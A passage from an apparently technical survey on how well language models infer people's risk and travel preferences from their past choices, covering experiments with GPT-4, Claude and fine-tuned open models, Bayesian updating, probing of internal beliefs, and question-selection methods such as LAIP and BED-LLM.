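The 2024 experiment shows in more detail how learning grows with the number of choices. Kim and colleagues simulated 100 customers, using parameters estimated from real people whose attitudes were not extreme, and gave GPT-4 up to 175 error-free choices from each. They then estimated the slope relating the parameters implied by GPT-4's recommendations to the customers' true parameters. The slope would be 1 if the recommendations fully reflected the differences between customers and 0 if they did not reflect them at all.

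| Past choices in the prompt | Slope for risk aversion (ρ) | Slope for disappointment aversion (β) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| 25 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| 75 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| 175 | 0.47 | 0.12 |

GPT-4 gave more cautious advice to more cautious customers, but even with 175 choices, its advice reflected less than half of the difference in their caution. More data had no clear effect for disappointment aversion. GPT-5 therefore has the same weakness as this much earlier model.

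The prompt may be partly responsible. Kim and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the solutions the customer would like most, without mentioning risk or disappointment. When they asked it to explain its recommendations, it listed consistency, risk and expected return, but nothing resembling disappointment. They do not claim their prompt is the best possible, and they suggest that naming the relevant attitudes might help.

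Models also start from different attitudes to risk. Without any history, GPT-5 recommended whatever maximised the average return, whereas GPT-4's recommendations implied a $\rho$ of about 0.65, close to that of the median person. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) found that GPT-4o and o1-mini, when playing the part of human participants in lottery games, were more risk-averse than the real participants. A cautious customer would therefore be a harder test for GPT-5 than for a model that is already cautious by default.

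### Conventional methods on the same histories

Kim and colleagues also gave the histories to simple machine-learning methods, including a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and support vector regression, which fits a curve to the data and ignores small errors. These methods have no built-in information about money, customers or risk. For each customer in the grid, the researchers divided the error after 125 choices by the error after 5. The conventional methods had a lower error after 125 choices for every customer.

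Their improvement shows that the longer histories contain usable information, so if a language model does no better with 125 choices than with 5, the reason isn't a lack of information in the additional choices.

A ratio of errors measures improvement rather than accuracy, so the conventional methods did not necessarily give better advice. A method whose error falls from 20% to 5% has a ratio of 0.25, while a model whose error stays at 4% has a ratio of 1, even though its advice is better throughout. Language models start with a rough idea of how people invest, which helps most when there are few choices to learn from and leaves less room to improve afterwards.

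The conventional methods also had trouble with recovery. The random forest failed to recover $\beta$ for values from 0 to 0.3. Raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.3 only moves the price-ratio threshold for an even split from 1 to 1.3, so its most distinctive effect appears in a narrow range of problems. An economist who knew the utility function could use it to estimate both parameters directly, but neither the random forest nor the language models had been given the function.

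### When the choices contain errors

Attitudes to risk are much easier to infer from the simulated customers' choices than from real people's. The simulated customers never make mistakes or change their preferences, which exactly fit the formula the researchers later use to score the model. Their choices score a perfect 1 on the critical cost efficiency index. The 1,182 real people in Kim and colleagues' data, who did a version of the investment task for Choi, Kariv, Müller and Silverman (2014), scored 0.88 on average.

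The 2024 study put 25 choices from each of these people in GPT-4's prompt. Among 323 people with moderate attitudes, the slope for risk aversion was 0.19, half the slope with 25 error-free choices. The slope for disappointment aversion was indistinguishable from zero. GPT-4's advice may not be the only reason the slopes were so low. The "true" parameters were estimated from people's erratic choices, and errors in those estimates flatten the slope even if the advice is good.

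Without any choices in the prompt, GPT-4's recommendations implied an average $\beta$ of −0.05. With people's choices in the prompt, the average rose to 0.04, closer to the human average of 0.28. But GPT-4 barely distinguished disappointment-averse people from the rest, so the averages alone would overstate how well it learned each person's preferences.

An adviser also has to decide whether to copy errors in a person's past choices. One participant in the 2014 experiment repeatedly bought more of whichever asset was more expensive. In one problem, a dollar in the first state cost nearly twice as much as a dollar in the second, and the participant bought 33.3 in the first and 17 in the second. The states were equally likely, so swapping the two amounts would have bought the same gamble for 18% less. No preference for money can justify this mistake, which the participant made in 8 of 25 choices.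 Given this person's choices, GPT-4 made the same mistake less often, in 4 of its recommendations.

People's answers also vary from one day to the next. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) used real people's repeated answers to a question about their risk tolerance and measured how much a language model's investment advice changed when only that answer changed. Models asked for advice rely on the stated tolerance more than on any other fact about the client, so noise in a single answer can lead to very different recommendations for the same person on different days. A history of several choices is less affected by this noise, because one odd choice counts for less among many.

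Misjudged advice matters when people follow it. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 employees in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension among 11 products, then showed each an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations ended up in the final portfolios. The recommendations were fixed in advance, so this figure reflects how far people move towards advice that isn't tailored to their preferences.

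### Predictions for real people

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, ran the closest test with real people. Their 267 American participants each chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf, and then made 13 new choices themselves. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 saw a participant's first 13 choices, another saw only the written instructions, and both predicted the new choices. Participants had a reason to take care because the agents' decisions could determine their bonus.

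| What the prediction used | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |
| A standard risk-aversion model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

Claude predicted better from past choices than from the instructions, but by only three points. With just two well-chosen past choices, it predicted as well as it did from the instructions. Two easy choices, where one lottery was plainly better, were less useful because nearly everyone makes them the same way.

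The easy problems also inflate the overall figures. Working from past choices, Claude was right about 99% of the easy problems but only about 69% of the hard ones, where the lotteries were close in value or had more outcomes. It was right 70% of the time on a third kind of problem, which tested for patterns that contradict expected utility but that Gul's theory of disappointment can accommodate. For example, a participant might first choose between a certain prize and an 80% chance of a larger one, and then between a 25% chance of the first prize and a 20% chance of the larger one. The second pair is the first with every probability divided by four, so expected utility requires the same preference in both. Many people nonetheless choose the certain prize in the first pair and the chance of the larger prize in the second.

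Participants who showed more of these patterns were harder to predict, especially from their written instructions. Each additional pattern (out of four) lowered the accuracy of predictions from instructions by 4.1 points and from choices by 2.6 points. For participants who showed none, predictions from instructions and from choices were about equally accurate. Ellis and Huang suggest that more complicated preferences are harder to put into words but still show in a person's choices.

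The participants' instructions seem to have fallen short mainly because of how they were written. When Claude wrote instructions from the same choices and under the same guidelines, the predictions were almost as good as those from the choices themselves. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants', and referred to expected value much more often. Participants wrote more often about the chance of the highest prize. They were also poor judges of which method suited them. Among those for whom one agent did better, 56% picked that agent, which is not clearly better than chance.

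The standard model in the last row of the table, which has one parameter for risk aversion and a logit rule for errors, did as well as Claude. The two made the same prediction 80% of the time. Claude therefore extracted about as much from 13 choices as an economist would with a textbook formula, without being told which formula to use. But the experiment can't determine whether Claude found the participants' preferences or just a good rule of thumb for predicting their choices, because we don't know real people's true parameters. A more flexible model from prospect theory, which allows for the patterns that expected utility rules out, gave similar results, as did GPT-5.4.

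When a prompt contained choices and instructions that conflicted, Claude's answers matched the prediction based on the instructions 67% of the time, and GPT-5.4's did so 49% of the time. An assistant's estimate of a person's attitude to risk may therefore depend on how its developer trained it to treat instructions.

Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, tested whether GPT-4 could predict patients' choices between two kidneys for transplant. The kidneys differed in how long the patient would wait and how long the kidney would work well or poorly. GPT-4 predicted one choice for each of 605 patients and was right 75.5% of the time after seeing one earlier choice, 78.2% after three and 80.0% after five. The patients were synthetic, drawn from a statistical model of real patients' answers, so they differed in realistic ways but their choices still came from a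 formula. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models predicted average patients' choices about 70% of the time. If that figure is comparable, one earlier choice gave about half of the total gain from 70% to 80%, much as two choices did for Ellis and Huang's participants.

### Whether the estimates fit any single utility function

So far, the researchers have treated a model's advice as if it came from a utility function. Kim and colleagues had grounds for this, because GPT-4's recommendations averaged 1.000 on the index of consistency when the prompt contained 25 error-free choices, and 0.97 when it contained real people's choices. But GPT-4 gave all 25 recommendations in one reply, so it could make them consistent with each other. Consistency is harder when a model answers separate questions about the same person, phrased in different ways.

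Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, set such a test for six models. They gave each model a person's description of their preferences, such as wanting a low fare above all, even if the flight is less convenient. They then asked for the most the person would pay for a given flight, apartment or hotel room. In a second kind of question, they described two offers with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the offers equally attractive.

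The two kinds of answer should fit together. An offer's utility is the value of the item minus its price. If a model's answers for items $x$ and $y$ are $V(x)$ and $V(y)$, and the prices are $p$ and $q$, the price of $y$ should be able to rise by

$$[V(y) - q] - [V(x) - p]$$

Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay at most 300 dollars for a slow flight and 400 for a fast one. If the slow flight costs 220 dollars and the fast one 360, the traveller gains 80 dollars of value from the first and 40 from the second, so the fast flight would have to be 40 dollars cheaper to match the slow one. If the same model, asked directly, answers that the fast flight could cost 25 dollars more and still match the slow one, its two answers would lead to different recommendations.

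Ford and colleagues looked for the set of item values that best explained all of a model's answers about one person. Each item could have any value, so a poor fit could not result from choosing the wrong formula for how people weigh time against money. They asked each model the same 300 questions 15 times, always in a fresh prompt, to separate lasting disagreements from random variation. The table's percentages for the three kinds of item are the typical remaining error relative to the listed prices.

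| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Pairs of offers where the two kinds of question disagree | Pairs where they favour opposite offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 85% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 77% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 83% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 65% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 88% | 10.4% |
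| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 42% | 2.1% |

For five of the six models, no single set of values could explain the answers for any of the nine descriptions tested. For Qwen, the test ruled out a single set of values for only four of the nine. But Qwen's answers varied so much between repetitions that chance could account for more of the disagreement, so this result does not make it the most coherent model. Its remaining errors for flights and hotels were the largest of the six.

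The hotel figures are hard to compare with the rest, though they look alarming. That test had only three rooms, rated from half a star to five stars, at prices from 100 to 1,000 dollars a night. It had three values to fit to 23 average answers, while the flight test had 19 values for 38 answers. Having fewer values to adjust leaves more of the disagreement.

Disagreements were smaller when all the questions were of one kind. A model's direct answer about two offers rarely implied a different choice from the sum of its answers along a route through a third offer. But small errors added up over longer routes. With GPT-5.5, the gap between the direct answer and the sum grew from about 6% of the price over two steps to about 12% over sixteen, and with GPT-OSS it grew from 8% to 36%.

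Researchers can estimate a model's willingness to pay from its choices between offers, without asking it for dollar amounts. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) did this for hotel rooms. The estimates were generally higher than the human figures used for comparison, and they shifted when the prompt included a history of cheap or expensive choices. A history of choices also changed the recommended investments in Kim and colleagues' experiments. However, the values estimated with a history in the prompt can still be wrong.

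Ford and colleagues did not put their questions to people. People's answers about what they would pay also depend on the wording, so language models may be no less consistent than the people they stand in for. Even so, the inconsistency is a problem for an assistant that has to act on the answers. If it ranks flights by the most a traveller would pay, it will sometimes book a different flight than if it had compared the offers directly, and it cannot tell from the answers which flight the traveller would prefer.

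## Updating an estimate of a person choice by choice

An assistant can avoid such contradictions by keeping one explicit estimate of what the traveller wants and basing every recommendation on it. The assistant has to update this estimate as the traveller makes more choices, and it can use Bayes' rule to calculate the size of each change.

### Bayes' rule for an unknown preference

Write $\theta$ for a possible preference. Before a choice, the assistant gives each possible preference a probability $P(\theta)$, called the prior. After the choice, the rule replaces it with a new probability, the posterior:

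$$P(\theta \mid \text{choice}) = \frac{P(\text{choice} \mid \theta)\, P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(\text{choice} \mid \theta')\, P(\theta')}$$

The likelihood, $P(\text{choice} \mid \theta)$, is the probability that someone with preference $\theta$ would make this choice. The denominator adds up the numerator over all possible preferences, so that the new probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose there are three equally common types of traveller, and each has to choose between a cheap slow flight and an expensive fast one. The probability of taking the cheap flight is 0.88 for a price-minded traveller, 0.12 for a time-minded one and 0.50 for an indifferent one. (Under the logit choice rule, 0.88 corresponds to a utility difference of 2.) When a new traveller takes the cheap flight, the assistant multiplies each type's prior of one third by the probability that this type would take that flight, which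 gives 0.293, 0.040 and 0.167. Dividing these by their sum, 0.5, gives updated probabilities of 0.59 for price-minded, 0.08 for time-minded and 0.33 for indifferent.

The posterior then becomes the prior for the next choice. If the traveller takes the cheap flight again, the probability that they are price-minded rises to 0.75. If they take the fast one instead, the price-minded and time-minded types become equally likely, and indifference becomes the best explanation.

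| Choices so far | Price-minded | Time-minded | Indifferent | Chance of taking the cheap flight next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Cheap | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Cheap, cheap | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.78 |
| Cheap, fast | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

The last column gives the average of the three types' chances of taking the cheap flight, weighted by the probability of each type. An assistant that concluded from one choice that the traveller was price-minded would put that chance at 0.88 instead of the correct 0.69. The order of the choices doesn't matter, because the product of the likelihoods is the same.

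### Untrained models on the flight task

The flight task grew out of a game in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022). The researchers paired people online and gave one player in each pair hidden weights on eight flight features. That player described the flight they wanted, and the other tried to book it. A request for "the JetBlue flight" suggests that the airline matters to the traveller, even if that flight is also the most expensive. The researchers' program used Bayes' rule to infer the weights from both the chosen flight and the wording. It was 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than versions that used the wording only to identify the flight.

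Qiu and colleagues removed the wording, so the assistant had to learn from choices alone. Each conversation lasted five rounds, with three flights in each. Each simulated traveller gave each of the four features one of five weights, which makes 5⁴ − 1, or 624, travellers after excluding the one who cares about none of them. After every round, the researchers tested the assistant on 100 new sets of flights without telling it the answers.

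For comparison, they wrote a program called the Bayesian assistant, which applies Bayes' rule exactly. It starts by giving all 624 sets of weights the same probability. The simulated travellers always take the flight with the highest utility, so the likelihood of a choice under any set of weights is either 1 or 0, and each choice rules out the sets that do not fit it. The program then recommends the best flight according to the average of the remaining sets.

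The researchers also had 720 people act as the assistant. Each person recommended flights to one traveller from a subset of 48. The table shows how often each assistant recommended the right flight. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
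| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |

The smallest models barely did better than guessing and learned almost nothing after the first round. Some larger models did learn, including Llama 3 70B, which improved by 13 points. That was more than people improved, but less than the Bayesian assistant's 23 points. When people had little evidence, they often relied on a simple rule, such as always recommending the cheapest flight.

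All these models are old, so the results are weak evidence of how the best current ones would do. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, the much newer Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well as a standard economic model.

The researchers looked for the source of the problem in Gemma 2 9B. Its recommendations did not improve when they asked it to reason step by step, gave it the features as plain numbers or extended the conversation to 30 rounds. But when they asked it to rate the traveller's preference for each feature from 1 to 5, and calculated the best flight from those ratings, accuracy rose from 37% to 48%. Gemma's ratings therefore contained information that its recommendations did not use. Gemma also seemed to make little use of preferences it was given. When the researchers put the Bayesian assistant's estimate of the preferences in the prompt, Gemma's own recommendations were still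 right only 38% of the time.

### Why a best guess can teach more than the right answer

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned the three smaller models on 6,240 five-round conversations, ten for each simulated traveller, and compared two kinds of training example. In oracle teaching, the assistant in the example always recommends the flight the traveller goes on to choose. In Bayesian teaching, it makes the same recommendation as the Bayesian assistant, which is often wrong, especially in the early rounds.

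The models learned more from the Bayesian assistant's guesses than from the oracle's. After five rounds, Gemma was right 76% of the time with Bayesian teaching and 61% with oracle teaching. Llama scored 75% and 62%, and Qwen 68% and 53%. All three also kept improving from round to round, which they had not done before training.

This is surprising because the oracle's examples contain no mistakes. A likely explanation is that the right answer often depends on information the assistant does not yet have. Suppose 1,000 travellers of the three types above have each taken one cheap flight. The Bayesian assistant recommends the cheap flight to all of them in the next round, but about 690 take it and 310 take the fast one. The true choices therefore give a model different answers for identical histories during training, whereas the Bayesian assistant's guesses always give it the answer that the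 evidence supports.

With enough examples, a model trained on the true choices would also learn the correct probability for the cheap flight, 69%. The advantage of the guesses should therefore shrink as the training data grows. But the researchers saw no significant improvement when they tried more examples, so noisy answers may not be the whole explanation.

Mistakes in the training data do not help by themselves. The researchers trained Gemma on the true choices with 40% replaced by random wrong answers, which is roughly how often the Bayesian assistant errs over the five rounds. Gemma's accuracy after five rounds was only 45%.

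They also tested whether the Bayesian assistant taught well only because its prior matched the simulated travellers, who were equally likely to have any of the 624 sets of weights. They replaced this prior with Gemma's own assumptions about travellers, and then with the opposite of those assumptions. Gemma's accuracy after training fell from 76% to 71% with the first replacement and 66% with the second. Both were still far above the 37% it scored without training, so a teacher can evidently demonstrate how to revise beliefs even when its own initial beliefs are wrong.

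Bayesian teaching also made Gemma more sensitive to how much a choice reveals. A choice between two flights that differ only in price is direct evidence of how much the person cares about price, while a choice between flights that differ in every feature is harder to interpret. The untrained model did no better after informative choices than after uninformative ones. Both trained versions did better after informative choices, and the difference was larger with Bayesian teaching.

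### Hotels, online shopping and real travellers

A model could do well on the flight task by learning facts about simulated air travellers. Qiu and colleagues therefore tested whether the skill carried over to two tasks that were not used in fine-tuning. One replaced flights with hotels, described by price, rating, amenities and distance to the centre. The other used real products from an online shop, with long descriptions in ordinary language. A simulated shopper might want a machine-washable shirt in size XL, and the model had to work this out from the shopper's choices.

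The table shows accuracy after five rounds. The last column gives the best available comparison, which is the Bayesian assistant in the case of flights and hotels, and a model trained directly on shopping conversations in the case of products. The researchers could not build a Bayesian assistant for shopping because they could not list everything a shopper might want.

| Task and model | Untrained | Trained on true flight choices | Trained on Bayesian guesses about flights | Comparison |
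|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights, Gemma | 37% | 61% | 76% | 81% |
| Flights, Llama | 38% | 62% | 75% | 81% |
| Flights, Qwen | 37% | 53% | 68% | 81% |
| Hotels, Gemma | 37% | 53% | 66% | 81% |
| Hotels, Llama | 41% | 56% | 65% | 81% |
| Hotels, Qwen | 36% | 48% | 59% | 81% |
| Shopping, Gemma | 54% | 61% | 73% | 84% |
| Shopping, Llama | 59% | 63% | 70% | 82% |
| Shopping, Qwen | 43% | 66% | 69% | 81% |

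The hotel task is close to the original, with four features and the same kind of weights. The shopping results are better evidence of a general skill, because the models had to find the relevant features in the text. Bayesian teaching again did better than oracle teaching, though for Qwen the difference on shopping was small enough to be due to chance.

The advantage was less clear with real travellers. The researchers asked 500 people to rate their own preferences and then choose a flight in each of five rounds. The untrained models predicted these choices well from the start, probably because most people want cheaper flights, but they did not improve. The trained models became more accurate over the rounds. Bayesian teaching still beat oracle teaching, but it beat no training in only some of the model families.

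People's choices matched their stated preferences only 60% of the time. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to people acting inconsistently with their preferences. The mismatch may also come from the ratings, since a five-point scale only crudely records how someone weighs an hour against 50 dollars. The Bayesian-taught Gemma was best at predicting the flights that the stated preferences implied. The untrained Gemma was the most accurate at first but became less accurate as it saw more choices.

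The Bayesian-taught models also predicted real people's choices better than the Bayesian assistant did. The researchers see this as a sign that language models handle noise better than symbolic programs. But their program was unusually fragile. It assumed that travellers never make mistakes, so one careless choice could permanently rule out a traveller's true weights. In the example with three types of traveller, a surprising choice lowers the probability of the right answer but not to zero. A Bayesian assistant that used the logit choice rule might have done better with real people, but the researchers did not test one.

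### Looking for beliefs inside the trained models

A correct recommendation is weak evidence of correct beliefs, so Tsvilodub and colleagues examined the internals of the fine-tuned models from this study, mainly Gemma. On the fifth round, the Bayesian-taught Gemma agreed with the Bayesian assistant 84% of the time, and the oracle-taught Gemma agreed with it 69% of the time. Gemma without this fine-tuning was close to chance.

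The Bayesian-taught model's errors were also more reasonable. When it disagreed with the Bayesian assistant, it gave the assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and the third choice 17%. For the oracle-taught model, the figures were 48% and 26%. Both models were overconfident, giving the flight they recommended an average probability of more than 70%, compared with 46% for the Bayesian assistant under the logit rule.

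#### Reading the beliefs with probes

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. A linear probe is a formula for predicting something from a weighted sum of these numbers. If the probe succeeds, the hidden state contains that information in an easily readable form. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained probes to predict the probabilities the Bayesian assistant assigned to the five possible weights for price, duration, stops and departure time.

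The beliefs became readable to the probes from about layers 15 to 25 of Gemma's 42. The researchers measured the probes' error as a divergence, which is zero when two distributions match exactly. For beliefs before the final choice, the error fell to 0.25 in the Bayesian-taught model and 0.40 in the oracle-taught one. Giving every weight the same probability would score between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the feature. The probes did little better than that in the untrained model, so they were reading something the fine-tuning had added and not doing the inference themselves.

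#### Changing the beliefs

A hidden state can contain information that doesn't affect the model's answer. To test whether the models used the information, the researchers altered the models' hidden states. For a belief such as "this traveller likes long flights", they averaged the hidden states from the 500 training conversations in which the Bayesian assistant held that belief most strongly. They then mixed this average in equal parts with the model's hidden states after the fourth round and checked the model's recommendation in the fifth.

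If the model acts on its beliefs, its recommendation should change when the new belief would change the Bayesian assistant's recommendation, and stay the same otherwise. The researchers averaged the success rates for the two cases, so a model that never changes its recommendation scores 0.5. The Bayesian-taught Gemma scored 0.77 and the oracle-taught one 0.52. Adding random numbers of the same overall size had almost no effect, which suggests that the changes in recommendation depended on the content of the belief.

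This evidence is partial for several reasons. The change worked well only when the researchers made it across many tokens and several layers. In the upper layers, the beliefs were still readable, but altering them no longer affected the answer. The effect was also weaker in Llama and close to chance in Qwen, although Qwen too had become much better at the task.

The researchers also swapped the two models' beliefs. The oracle-taught Gemma's score rose from 0.52 to 0.61 when it used the Bayesian-taught model's beliefs, and the Bayesian-taught model's score fell from 0.77 to 0.61 when it used the oracle-taught model's beliefs. Bayesian teaching therefore seems to have improved both the beliefs and how the model uses them, since better beliefs closed only part of the gap.

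In a further test, a program calculated the best flight from the beliefs that the probes had read. For the Bayesian-taught Gemma, this raised agreement with the Bayesian assistant only from 84% to 86%, so the model was already using nearly everything the probes could find. For the oracle-taught Gemma, agreement rose from 69% to 78%. In Llama, the gains were 3 points for the Bayesian-taught model and 10 for the oracle-taught one, but in Qwen they were 7 and 6. The conclusion that Bayesian teaching improves the use of beliefs therefore doesn't hold for all three models.

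#### A running estimate or a fresh calculation

The Bayesian assistant updates its estimate after each round, so it no longer needs the earlier choices. It would get the same result by multiplying the likelihoods of all the choices at the end. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested whether the Bayesian-taught Gemma is closer to updating each round or to combining all the choices at the end. They did this by limiting which earlier parts of the conversation it could use at each point.

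Agreement with the Bayesian assistant fell from 84% to 56% when each recommendation could use only the feedback from the round before, as with a running estimate. Agreement fell only to 68% when the final recommendation could use all the earlier rounds directly. The model therefore seems to rely more on the whole history than on an estimate carried forward, though neither description fits it fully.

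### Leaving the arithmetic to a program

Fine-tuning builds an approximate version of Bayes' rule into the model. Another approach is to have an ordinary program do the calculation. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) propose such a method, called LAIP, in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*. The language model lists hypotheses about what a person wants and, for each one, estimates how likely the person would be to take each available action if that hypothesis were true. After every action, the program uses these estimates to update the probability of each hypothesis by Bayes' rule.

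In the main example, someone looking for lunch sees an open Chinese restaurant but walks past it towards a Japanese one. When the person gets close enough to see that the Japanese restaurant is closed, they turn back and eat Chinese food. The best explanation is that the person likes Japanese food most, then Chinese, then Mexican, which was also available. LAIP, using GPT-4o, started with 20 equally likely hypotheses and gave this one a final probability of 48.4%. GPT-4o alone gave it 1.2% when asked for the probabilities directly and 11.9% when told to reason step by step. Two other prompting methods increased the probability that the person preferred Chinese food, which is what the final choice alone would suggest.

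Gelpí and colleagues then tried seven language models on ten such walks. LAIP's probabilities correlated with those of an exact Bayesian calculation for every model, and the correlation reached 0.94 for GPT-4o. No model's direct answers correlated significantly with the exact calculation. When the language model did LAIP's final multiplication itself, GPT-4o performed just as well, but several smaller models did much worse. For a strong model, most of the benefit seems to come from considering each hypothesis separately rather than from accurate arithmetic.

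The method can also account for choices that reveal little about a person's preferences. In another example, Alice likes Thai and Indian food but eats something else on three of four occasions because she is ill or has few options. LAIP gave her true preferences a probability of 37%, compared with 5% when the model answered directly. The direct answer gave a 62% probability to a taste for plain or comfort food. LAIP does better here because it considers how likely each choice would be under different preferences. If Alice would have eaten the same meal whatever she liked, the meal is no evidence about her tastes.

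LAIP did less well on a set of 300 scenarios about people searching for objects in an apartment. It answered 67.5% of the questions about their goals correctly, compared with 34.0% for GPT-4 alone and 74.0% for people. But when the searcher had a false belief, it scored 46.6%, little better than GPT-4's 42.7%.

#### Choosing which question to ask

An assistant that can ask questions doesn't have to wait for informative choices. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, use a language model to propose questions and a program to select the one that should reveal the most. The measure is expected information gain:

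$$\text{EIG}(x) = H[p(y; x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[p(y \mid \theta; x)]\big]$$

Here $x$ is a question, $y$ is the answer, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The formula takes the uncertainty about the answer and subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the assistant knew the person's preference.

Suppose the assistant can ask one of two questions of a traveller who may be any of the three types. It could ask whether they would take the cheap slow flight or the fast expensive one, or whether they prefer a window or an aisle seat. If half of each type prefer the window, both answers are as unpredictable as a coin toss, which has 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the traveller's type would lower the uncertainty about the flight to 0.69 bits on average but would not change the uncertainty about the seat. The flight question therefore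 has an expected gain of 0.31 bits and the seat question has none. Choosing questions only by how unpredictable their answers are would rank the two equally.

The program needs a set of hypotheses to calculate this. The language model generates them from the conversation so far and checks each against every earlier answer. The program discards those that do not fit and gives the rest equal probability.

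Choudhury and colleagues tested the method on the game of 20 Questions with six language models. The method raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points compared with asking the model for its next question. The table shows the results for GPT-4o when it had to identify a celebrity.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o asks whatever it likes | 45% |
| GPT-4o chooses from the candidate questions | 50% |
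| Full method without discarding hypotheses that conflict with earlier answers | 52% |
| Program chooses the question with the most unpredictable answer | 64% |
| Full method | 86% |

Checking against earlier answers made a large difference because GPT-4o often proposed people who did not fit those answers. Its list of possibilities, like the untrained models' estimates in the flight task, did not reliably reflect the evidence.

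In a second test, the assistant asked five multiple-choice questions about a user's taste in films and then recommended ten films. The full method earned higher ratings than direct prompting, but the improvement was smaller than for identifying celebrities in 20 Questions. Choosing the question with the most unpredictable answer brought no improvement. A language model played all 200 users from written profiles and rated the recommendations, so the test does not show whether real people would have preferred the full method's recommendations.

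LAIP and BED-LLM let researchers see the hypotheses and their probabilities, which are hard to extract from a fine-tuned model. But they can only find a preference that the language model has proposed. If the model never proposes that a traveller avoids a particular airport, no number of choices will raise the probability of that explanation. Gelpí and colleagues also warn that a model may propose stereotyped hypotheses about people, in which case applying Bayes' rule will only identify the best of a biased list. Checking more hypotheses makes it less likely that the right one is missing, but it takes more computation, since LAIP makes a separate request to the language model for each hypothesis.

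## Predicting human choices with models trained on behavioural experiments

A language model can predict a person's choices without any information about that person, as long as it can predict what most people would choose. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, without training it for the task. They used 28 life stories, each a few paragraphs long, and varied details such as income, age at death and hardship at work. In one story, a folk musician tours with her brothers, collects cowboy boots, never marries and dies of meningitis.

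The researchers showed pairs of stories to 2,907 Americans, weighted to match the adult population, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4 answered the same question about the same pairs in the role of an adult American. The human results were unpublished, so the model could not have learned them in training.

Two people who saw the same pair of stories chose the same one 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a person about 66% of the time when it answered immediately and 68% when it reasoned first, so its choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's did.

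### Why a model can beat another person

Always guessing the more popular story beats copying another person for the same reason that predicting yes for everyone beat predicting yes at random in the earlier polling example (70% against 58%). If a share $p$ of people prefer the more popular story, the advantage of always guessing it is

$$p - [p^2 + (1-p)^2] = (1-p)(2p-1)$$

This is positive for any $p$ between 50% and 100%. The model needs to know only which story is more popular.

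People are also inconsistent. When they saw the same pair again four weeks later, they repeated their choice 74% of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that people answer as if at random about 30% of the time, and that without this randomness the average pair would split them 80 to 20. With it, the split is about 71 to 29 (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71), so always guessing the more popular story would be right about 71% of the time, more often than GPT-5.4 was. The researchers estimate that GPT-5.4 identified the more popular story in 86% of pairs when it answered immediately and 92% when it reasoned, with standard errors of about 12 points.

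They also used each set of choices to work out how much income people or the model would give up for other things. GPT-5.4's immediate answers implied a value for a longer life about 45% higher than the human one, and a value for avoiding hardship at work about 30% lower. These differences could be due to chance, because the human figures are uncertain. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 predicted choices better, but its implied value for a longer life was more than twice the human one.

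The order of the stories also mattered. It affected GPT-5.4's immediate answers about five times as strongly as people's, and in the opposite direction.

The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and in another version added their answers to eight questions on topics such as risk, money and longevity. Neither version brought a meaningful improvement. They write that their study cannot establish whether the model can reveal the preferences of specific individuals.

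### Training on records of choices

Researchers can fine-tune a model directly on the choices people make in experiments. They first turn each participant's session into text, which gives the instructions and then what the participant saw, did and was told on every trial. In one task, people learn which trees grow best in two gardens. The text gives each tree's leafiness and branchiness, the key the participant pressed to accept or reject it, and the points that followed.

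Double angle brackets around each key press let the training program find the choices. The program then adjusts the model's weights to make those choices more probable, and ignores errors in predicting the rest of the text. The quantity it minimises is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln P(\text{choice}_i \mid \text{all earlier text})$$

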